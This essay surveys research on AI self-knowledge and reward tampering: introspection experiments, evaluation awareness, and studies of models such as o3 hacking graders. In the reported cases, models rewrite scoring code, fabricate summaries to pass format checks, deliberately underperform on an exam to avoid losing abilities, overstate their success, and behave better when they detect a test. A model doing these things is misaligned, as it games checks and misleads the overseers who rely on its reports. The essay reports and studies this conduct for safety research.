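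The off-switch game also shows that a model can score well on a test without understanding it. Çağatan and Zhao found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the hidden measure of safety because it walked into the interruption and didn't try to disable it. But in its written reasoning, it mistook the interruption square for something to collect, and when the game shut it down, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

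In Gallego's version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually pressed the button when it had only reward to learn from. It also took a detour around the whisky, and evolution strategies produced the same two behaviours. But Claude also pressed the button with a fixed prompt, so it had not learned to do so from the reward. Gemini mostly left the button alone.

### Which objective does language model training resemble?

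Neither study trained a language model on the whisky game, so an answer has to be inferred from the training methods. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on some of the other games with the widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares the total scores of several attempts at the same task, then reinforces the choices made in the better attempts and discourages those made in the worse ones.

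GRPO does not estimate the value of the next step, so it does not make Q-learning's assumption that the next action will be the best one. If a model drank and then stumbled, the resulting low score would count against the drink as well as the stumbling. In this respect GRPO most resembles reward maximization. Other methods add a network that predicts the final score partway through an attempt. If that network learns from scores the model actually obtained, the same reasoning should apply. A2C, which works in a broadly similar way, learned to press the button.

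But learning from whole attempts is noisy. In the worked example, about 42% of the attempts that include the whisky would beat the detour by luck. A group of four attempts, the size Çağatan and Zhao used, could easily favour drinking. The difference of 1.3 points would become clear only over many groups.

An experiment by Langlois and Everitt is a reason to be cautious about the comparison. They built a machine with three levers, which give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The machine tends to pull the levers the agent's policy makes least likely, so an agent that took account of this would favour the worst lever. Evolution strategies did so and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settled on the best lever and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE, the simple method from which GRPO descends, behaved differently from all of these and did worst, averaging −0.54. Langlois and Everitt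 left a full explanation of its behaviour to later work.

REINFORCE went wrong when the program credited an action other than the one the policy had picked. Language model training usually avoids this because the program credits the text the model wrote, and the harness blocks or alters commands only afterwards. The alteration is then part of the learner's environment, as it is for a Q-learner whose record lists intended actions. If this inference is right, such training will tend to teach models to avoid changes to themselves that lower their scores, and to get around a supervisor whose interventions do the same. Models can learn either behavior this way only if the change or intervention happens during training and affects the score of the same attempt.

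They also require the model to find the better behaviour by chance. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, which tended to settle on the first strategy that earned a reward. In a boat race that rewards the agent for crossing certain squares, the models learned to step back and forth over one square. They never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem in the game where the researchers tried them.

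In one game, training taught the agent to destroy itself. A robot must cross an island to reach a goal, and it breaks if it enters the water. Breaking ends the game without a special penalty, while the agent loses a point for each further move. The smaller models came to treat the water as the goal, probably because both end the game. Training reinforced this mistake because an agent that entered the water at once lost fewer points than one that wandered for 50 moves. The 7-billion-parameter model made the same mistake. The largest model reached the real goal reliably in one training run, but not in the others.

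## What do language models know about themselves, and how did they come to know it?

When asked what they are, current language models usually answer that they are neural networks that run on servers and that engineers trained on large amounts of text. AIXI cannot represent this idea, but language models learned it from their training, much as they learned about volcanoes, without anyone having to write it into their design. This explains the answer but doesn't establish how much a model knows about the system it is describing.

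Self-knowledge could mean several things for a language model. It can know facts about language models in general, and facts about its own case, such as who built it and whether someone is testing it. It can predict what it will do and which tasks it can complete. It may also have some access to its internal states as it runs. A model that does well on one of these may do badly on another.

### From text about AI to "I am a language model"

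*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) traces language models' descriptions of themselves to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text that includes papers, textbooks and code about language models, so it learns how engineers build and test them. But this stage rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it fits the model itself. In the later stage, developers reward accurate statements about the model. A model can therefore describe itself correctly without examining itself. As Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the usual type of network behind language models, simply because its developers trained it to.

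A model that knows the facts must also apply them to itself. Berglund and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Philosophers call what he lacks *self-locating knowledge*, and Maxwell doubted that a prediction machine would acquire it.

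The same researchers tested whether a model would act on facts it had learned from text without having seen examples of the behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One document might say that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and another that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The correct reply was in German, though the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German.

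When the descriptions always had the same wording, the models scored about 0%. When the researchers paraphrased each description in 300 ways, the models succeeded if the prompt named the chatbot, and sometimes if it named only the company. Larger models did better. The effect of paraphrasing may explain why models learn the general facts so well, since the internet repeats them in many wordings. It also suggests that models may struggle to learn facts that appear only once or twice, such as the layout of the server a particular agent runs on.

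### Facts about its own case

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to measure this knowledge broadly. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), it tests whether models know facts about themselves, recognize their own writing, can tell what setting they are being used in, and can follow instructions that depend on what they are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to answer in German if the reader is an AI and in English otherwise. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the models of 2024 scored above chance overall but far below people.

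Later models have become good at telling when someone is testing them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognize tests of its alignment and often understood their purpose. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

These results are hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the findings on situational awareness conflicted. A model that recognizes a public test may just remember it, and scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset rise with general knowledge. Whether a model recognizes a test from memory or from awareness of its situation matters less for an agent's safety than for theory, because the model can behave differently during the test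 in either case.

### Predicting its own behaviour

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) showed that models trained to make risky decisions could describe themselves as risk-seeking, although their training included no such descriptions. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues produced the same ability with about the smallest add-on to a network that the usual fine-tuning method allows. They also found that the network represented each trained habit separately, which looks more like a set of labels, one for each habit, than a general self-model.

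A model might describe itself correctly while knowing only what an outside observer could work out. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models with outsiders. They showed a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second character. At first, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o improved from 32.6% to 49.4% on new kinds of prompt.

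The researchers then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same examples, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o had a similar advantage over Llama in predicting its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues suspect that the network works out its answer internally and then reads the property off that answer, which would be the kind of reuse Hubinger expected. When they retrained GPT-4o to behave differently, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

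But the ability was narrow. Models could not predict how long a response would be or what they would name the main character of a story. They were also no better than outsiders at predicting whether a user's hints or doubts would sway their answers. If models predict themselves by working out their answers, their predictions will reflect changes already made to them but not the effects of future changes.

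The most extensive test so far is less favourable. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often twelve models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, lying, or breaking a company's rules while using tools. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in many situations, and also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship.

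| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When models could see the test questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were better than smaller models at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of AI assistants and apply it to themselves.

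Such a theory will often be wrong about a particular model, because most of the text it comes from describes earlier or fictional systems, and no text written before a model existed can describe how it turned out. This does little harm where models behave alike. But on the tests with tools and company rules, almost all of the variation that researchers could measure reliably was specific to the model, so a generic description is least useful there. Training a model on its own record helped only with the behaviour in that record. It also changed that behaviour, so the model ended up partly describing what it had been before the training. Binder and colleagues' retrained model did better, perhaps because they asked about single short answers, which a network can work out internally.

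Blandfort and Pawar asked models the same question about themselves and about others, as a test for a Cartesian blind spot would. Models' estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This is a systematic error about the self, but it concerns misconduct, not damage. It also looks more like reluctance than ignorance, because the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22 when the researchers asked which of two situations would bring out more of a behaviour instead of asking for a rate.

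Better training data may help models predict their own behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd mistakes that models make in ordinary use and edited the prompts to find the causes. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models trained on thousands of such results got better at predicting which edits would change their behaviour, including in types of test they had not trained on. Karvonen and colleagues are careful not to attribute the improvement to introspection.

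### Predicting its own success

An agent also needs to judge whether it can do a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 difficult software repairs, then asked fresh copies of each model how likely its repairs were to work. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models for estimates before they started command-line tasks.

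| Model | Task | Actual success | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repair | 35% | 38 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repair | 22% | 55 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repair | 27% | 34 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Command line | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | Command line | 55% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line | 42% | 38 points |

Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success on one harder command-line task at 88%, then failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, by far the strongest of the three models on these tasks, was also the least overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), however, tested somewhat older models and found that the newer and larger ones among them were usually no better at predicting their own success, though successive Claude models did improve.

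The models seem to be poor judges of whether code works, whoever wrote it, so their overconfidence doesn't seem to be specifically about themselves. When Kaddour and colleagues asked models to judge repairs by other companies' models, they were overconfident about those too. GPT-5.2-Codex was more generous to its own repairs, and Gemini 3 Pro to GPT's.

Seeing more of its own work does not reliably help a model predict whether it will succeed, either. As the repairs went on, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident in 97% of cases, but on average it lost slightly more confidence when it was about to succeed than when it was about to fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an attempt to train this ability by rewarding an agent when its confidence matched its results. The agent learned which tasks it would probably fail, but not which attempts at the same task would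 go wrong, so it improved by knowing the tasks better rather than by monitoring each attempt.

### Access to internal states

Lindsey looked for a more direct kind of self-knowledge by altering a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the network processes text. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it while the model was processing something unrelated. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They often reported it immediately, before writing anything from which they could have inferred it.

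A language model can sometimes detect that someone has interfered with its computation. But Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed to do so, and what they detected when they succeeded is in dispute. The interference resembles the harmless tampering from which Wyeth's variant of AIXI is supposed to learn that it is vulnerable.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the activations alone and instead used a prompt stating that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. They could not reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart, even when the prompt offered both as possible answers. They may have noticed only that something was unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) similarly found that models can detect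 a disturbance without reliably identifying the concept it contained. An agent could learn from such a vague signal that it is open to interference, but it would have trouble telling a fault in its own processing from a strange message.

Some of the failures come from training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that after only the first stage of training, Gemma 3 27B could not detect injections. It reported one about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. After the second stage it made no false reports, but at a moderate injection strength it detected only 10.8% of real injections. When the researchers removed the pattern of activations that goes with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false reports rose to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts, and that this hides an ability they have. They also traced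 part of the mechanism, in which early features respond to the injection and switch off later ones that would otherwise produce the answer "no".

A model may be able to pass a test of this kind without any general ability to inspect its own workings. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked which. After only the first stage of training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. But a simple classifier that read the model's activations could find the altered sentence 98.3% of the time very early in training, when the model itself was still guessing. The classifier scored 37.2% even on a network with random, untrained parameters. The disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to find, and the model only has to learn to report it. The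 model's score also depended heavily on where the disturbance was, falling to 37.7% when it was moved from the first layer to the seventh.

Studies of undisturbed models have often found no special access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result in calling the evidence mixed. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that could correctly report its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The model relied on the style of the sentence it had just written, which was evidence available to any reader.

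Even with perfect access to its activations, a model would not learn much about its hardware. Activations don't record how full the disk is or whether the power supply is failing. An agent has to look these up with a tool, as a system administrator would, and then recognize that it is running on that machine.

### Text that changes the model it describes

A language model that learns from text about AI may come to behave as the text describes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. They then asked each version to choose, as an AI assistant, between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful action after the first stage of training.

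| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

For each question, the "matching documents" were nearly 3,000 invented news articles, stories and papers about AIs in similar situations. Only the good examples also changed behaviour on questions without matching documents. Some of the effect survived the second stage of training. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the version with extra bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. The models were small, the questions offered only two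 options, and the second stage included no reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is unknown.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related Anthropic study from 2025, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward began to misbehave in other ways. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the training text included documents that broke the link between such exploits and being bad.

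People describe how AI systems behave, the next system learns from their descriptions, and people then write about that system. This loop is like the one in Kosoy's model, where a forecast helps to make itself true, but it runs through training and can take years. A model's knowledge of AI therefore partly causes the behavior it is knowledge of. Even a model that never acts while it is learning does not fit the usual picture of a learner studying a world that is unaffected by what people write about it.

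### Does the knowledge guide action?

An agent does not need introspection to avoid being crushed by an anvil. Models have plenty of general knowledge, which would be enough if they apply it to themselves when they act. The weak results on introspection therefore count less against the artifact view than they might seem to.

Barkan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models act on what they believe about themselves. They offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and earn a dollar if it succeeded and lose a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own estimates of success, but they did badly because those estimates were too high.

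Experience corrected this in some models but not in others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could see the results of its earlier contracts, was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 saw the same kind of record but hardly changed its estimates or decisions.

When a model decides on a contract, however, it has to state its chance of success, which prompts it for the self-knowledge it needs. An agent tidying a disk gets no such reminder. The chatbot experiment shows that a network can train on a description and still fail to act on it, and a model that readily says it runs on a computer might delete that computer's files without connecting the two. Asking a model questions can't settle whether it would make that connection when acting, so the better evidence comes from agents that have had the chance to stop their own processes.

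## Does reward tampering show that agents understand their own reward channel?

Agents have had many chances to interfere with their *reward channel*, the physical or software process that computes the reward and delivers it to the learner. This may be a short program on the computer where the agent is working, and an agent that can edit files may be able to edit that program too, although textbooks place the reward channel beyond the agent's control.

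*Reward tampering* means changing the reward channel itself. It is a special case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing what the designers intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacks by what they exploit. A model may pad its answers because graders like long ones, invent reasoning to go with a guessed answer, or exploit a judge's weaknesses. It may also alter the tests, logs and tools around it, which is the only one of these four hacks that is clearly tampering.

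Reward tampering is probably the best evidence for the obstacle view, because developers see it in real systems and the standard mathematics leaves it out. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that tampering can count as a problem of embedded agency, since people often regard the reward process as part of the agent. But an agent that changes its scoring on purpose has to know that it is being scored and roughly where the scoring happens. The same incident could therefore be evidence of both a flaw in the training setup and an agent that understands its situation fairly well.

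### Why would an agent change its own reward?

Everitt and colleagues study the question with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to change something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. Even when there is such a path, whether the agent has the incentive depends on the details.

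Their running example is a grid where a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is:

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The designers want diamonds, but the two weights start out reversed, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the robot visits the user, the user corrects both. The robot can also step on squares that flip the weights. With one diamond and two rocks in the area, the reward per step is 1 under the original weights, −1 under the corrected weights, and 3 if both weights are +1. An ideal reward maximizer therefore sets both to +1 and collects everything.

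When this robot plans at time k, it adds up the rewards it will in fact receive, each of which depends on the weights Θ (theta) in force at that later time:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

S is the state of the grid and m is the last step. In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an alternative for programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent judges every future by the reward function it has now:

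$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Flipping a weight then no longer makes a future look better to the agent by itself. A robot that now values only rocks expects no gain from a program that will later reward it for diamonds as well.

The weights also steer the robot's own later choices, however, so it may still care about them for that reason. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best policy would be for several designs:

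| How the agent plans | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets both weights to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current weights and allows for later changes to them | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses its current weights and ignores later changes to them | Lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

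An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no incentive to inflate its reward, but it may have an incentive to resist correction. As in the off-switch game, an agent that ignores changes to its reward function accepts correction but doesn't protect the function from accidents.

The results also depend on easily missed assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. This fails if other people or agents can read the reward function, because an agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues expect the assumptions to hold only partly in many settings.

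### Do trained networks aim at reward?

All of these designs maximize some explicit sum, but Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained network need not be maximizing reward. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimizer that engineers trained by rewarding it for eating pizza would choose the reward over the pizza.

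Turner's argument is about REINFORCE and similar methods, including GRPO. In these methods, the reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and the network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input. A network that got its rewards by eating pizza may therefore come to seek pizza. Training also can't strengthen tampering that the network never tries.

According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement is partly about which algorithms matter, because an agent that plans with a model of the world and its reward is more like the agents in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams.

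Turner has since accepted that language models weaken one of the original arguments. In 2022, Turner assumed that a network would settle on its goals before it had any concept of reward. But by the time a language model's reinforcement learning begins, it has read about rewards, graders and AIs that pursue reward, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner still expects that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer on its own.

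A network can collect reward by unintended means without aiming at reward. Evolution strategies, for example, learned to get past a supervisor without any notion of reward. Everitt and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence often precedes comprehension" to describe this possibility.

### What language models have done

In 2024, language models rarely tampered with their reward, even when researchers encouraged it. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious exploits, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model altered the code in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials.

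A year later, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported much higher rates in some settings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks, but in every run on one research task. In some cases o3 changed the scoring software, and in others it found answers stored for the grader. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on the research tasks as on the software tasks. o3 could see the whole scoring function on the research tasks, but those tasks were also harder and used a different harness.

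At least some of these cases were not misunderstandings of the task. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people it had paid to do well on its tasks.

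In the 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, reward hacking spread into wider misbehaviour such as sabotaging code. The researchers taught a model about possible exploits through documents or prompts, then trained it on coding tasks where those exploits worked, using environments from Anthropic's real training. The wider misbehaviour may depend on how a model comes to hack. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI applied some of the same tests to a version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning and found no misbehaviour. Successful hacking had been very rare in that stretch of training.

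Reinforcement learning seems to make models more inclined to exploit a flawed task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after such training, in eight settings. The rate of exploitation rose by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. In one setting, the model worked in customer service and had to send every customer a link for rating it. It could get better ratings by leaving out the link when the customer was angry. Everitt and colleagues would call this tampering with the input to the reward function, and file permissions would not prevent it.

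Results for the models of 2026 vary widely. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model changed a scoring system so that it always gave perfect scores. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But Gray Swan defines reward hacking broadly. Its examples include an agent that freed disk space by deleting a file another team was using, which has little to do with a reward channel.

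### Three routes to the same act

If an agent edits the program that scores it, the designers were wrong to assume that it could influence its reward only by doing the task, whatever led to the edit. What we can learn about the agent from the edit depends on where the behaviour came from.

An agent may learn to tamper with its reward because one attempt during training happened to alter the scoring program and scored well, so gradient descent made similar attempts more likely. It may also reproduce exploits described in its training text when it encounters similar situations. Or it may work out that a program will score it, what the program checks and how to satisfy those checks. Only the last of these requires a self-model, because the agent has to represent itself as the thing being scored.

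The origins can mix. A model may read about an exploit, try it and receive a reward for it, so that a habit replaces the original reasoning. But they lead to different expectations when researchers change the circumstances:

| What researchers change | Habit from training | Exploit copied from text | Reasoning about scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| They make it clear that the exploit no longer pays | It continues | It continues if the scene still looks familiar | It stops or changes |
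| They use a new kind of scorer | No exploit | No exploit | The model looks for one that fits |
| They remove text about exploits from the training data | Little change | It disappears | The model can still work it out, perhaps less often |
| They change what the model believes the grader rewards | Little change | Little change | Behaviour follows the new belief |

Some of the observed behaviour looks like habit. METR saw o3 try to read the answers to a programming contest from its surroundings, which did not contain them. METR counted this as hacking because training had probably instilled it. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) argues that much of the bad behaviour people meet in everyday use consists of such "reward-instilled reflexes", which it contrasts with "flexible reward-pursuit". It describes a Claude Opus model that made its work look more successful than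 it was. The model readily agreed that the user disliked this but kept doing it, whereas a model trying to win the user's approval would have stopped.

The effect of reasoning time is mixed too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every model they tested exploited its tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although in half the cases the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models, however, did so at least as often with no written reasoning, so exploitation evidently did not require an extended chain of thought in those models.

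Other cases look like reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to summarize several articles, one of which was missing. The model opened the scoring program's file, saw that the program checked only the answers' format, and made up a summary in the right format. It could hardly have picked up this particular shortcut from earlier training or from text, since it had to read the program to find it.

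OpenAI found that o3 reasoned about graders and oversight more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no such tests. The model also reasoned more about scoring in general on ordinary engineering tasks. This increase appeared even where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

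Written reasoning alone is weak evidence of whether a model understands its reward channel. A model may write "reward" when it only means doing well, or because text about AI often describes AIs this way. It may also act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested those beliefs directly by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents reported that the automated grader preferred one style of code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

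The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks. If f is a style of code, G is the grader and D is the developer, the measure is the difference between two rates:

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model uses style f when it believes the grader wants f and the developer doesn't. The second is how often it uses f when it believes the developer wants f and the grader doesn't. A positive difference means the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's.

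The documents mention a second authority because, in early trials that mentioned only one, models assumed that the others would agree with it. A model that used the grader's favourite style might have been trying to please its users. The method also keeps the preference out of the prompt, where a capable model might recognize a test. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

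They then applied it to versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Breaks the promise 40% of the time | 24% |
| Late in training | Breaks the promise 87% of the time | 9% |

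A fixed habit can't account for the difference between 87% and 9%, because both copies started from the same network and had the same training history up to the documents. In the tests of coding style, the model mainly became more sensitive to the grader during training, while its sensitivity to pairs of other authorities changed little. This suggests that the late version had not simply absorbed the documents better.

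Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its reward had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Blind selection and reasoning are therefore compatible, since selection can favour models that reason about their graders. These results come from experimental models on a limited range of tasks, mostly coding, and the released o3 had further training.

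Evidence from inside newer models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's own words mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that this awareness increases during training and is lower in ordinary use.

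One small experiment suggests that the newest models also adjust to tests of honesty. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line may have worked partly as a hint about how to behave, but it had little effect on the older model.

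This makes low rates of cheating harder to interpret. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws in an ordinary benchmark task with real flaws, and peralice tentatively thinks it takes advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

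### How good is the self-model?

A model that reasons about its grader is right that something usually scores its work in training, often a program with limits. AIXI could learn this too, because its hypotheses predict rewards as well as observations. It could discover how to take control of its reward and still misjudge what would happen if an anvil fell on its own hardware. Skilful tampering is therefore evidence against a blind spot about the reward channel, but little evidence about whether an agent foresees damage to its own computation.

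Models are also often wrong about their scoring. METR points out that its tests give no reward. The scores never reach the program that trained the model, so a model that tampers with a scoring program there to get reward has misjudged its situation. OpenAI found that o3 could recognize a test of alignment and still draw the wrong conclusion about which answer would score well. In samples of real use, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.01% of conversations with its coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. The model did not show in any of the confirmed cases that it knew it was in real use. Models seem to learn to expect graders in training and still expect them where there are none, much as Blandfort and Pawar's models applied a general theory of AI assistants to themselves.

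Better evidence would come from a model that pursues a score because it predicts how the score will affect it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified, but their measure can't tell the two apart. Only the second model has to predict that an outside process could change its own computation.

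One of OpenAI's tests comes close. The model takes an exam and learns from the accompanying material that a high score will lead developers to remove some of its abilities and withhold it from release. The released o3 deliberately did badly in 10.8% of attempts, and OpenAI judges that the threatened consequences were at least part of the reason. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased substantially in this version of the test, but not in one where low scores prevented release. AIXI could not represent such a threat. But o3 read about the consequences in the test material, so it had to apply the warning to itself but didn't have to discover the danger.

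## What do deployed agents do to their own code, memory and running processes?

Coding agents can harm themselves in ordinary use, not only in tests. They routinely start and stop programs, often on the computer that runs their own harness, and developers encourage this. GitHub, for example, introduces its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, with a sample task that tells it to kill whatever process is using a certain network port. An agent that kills the wrong process can stop itself.

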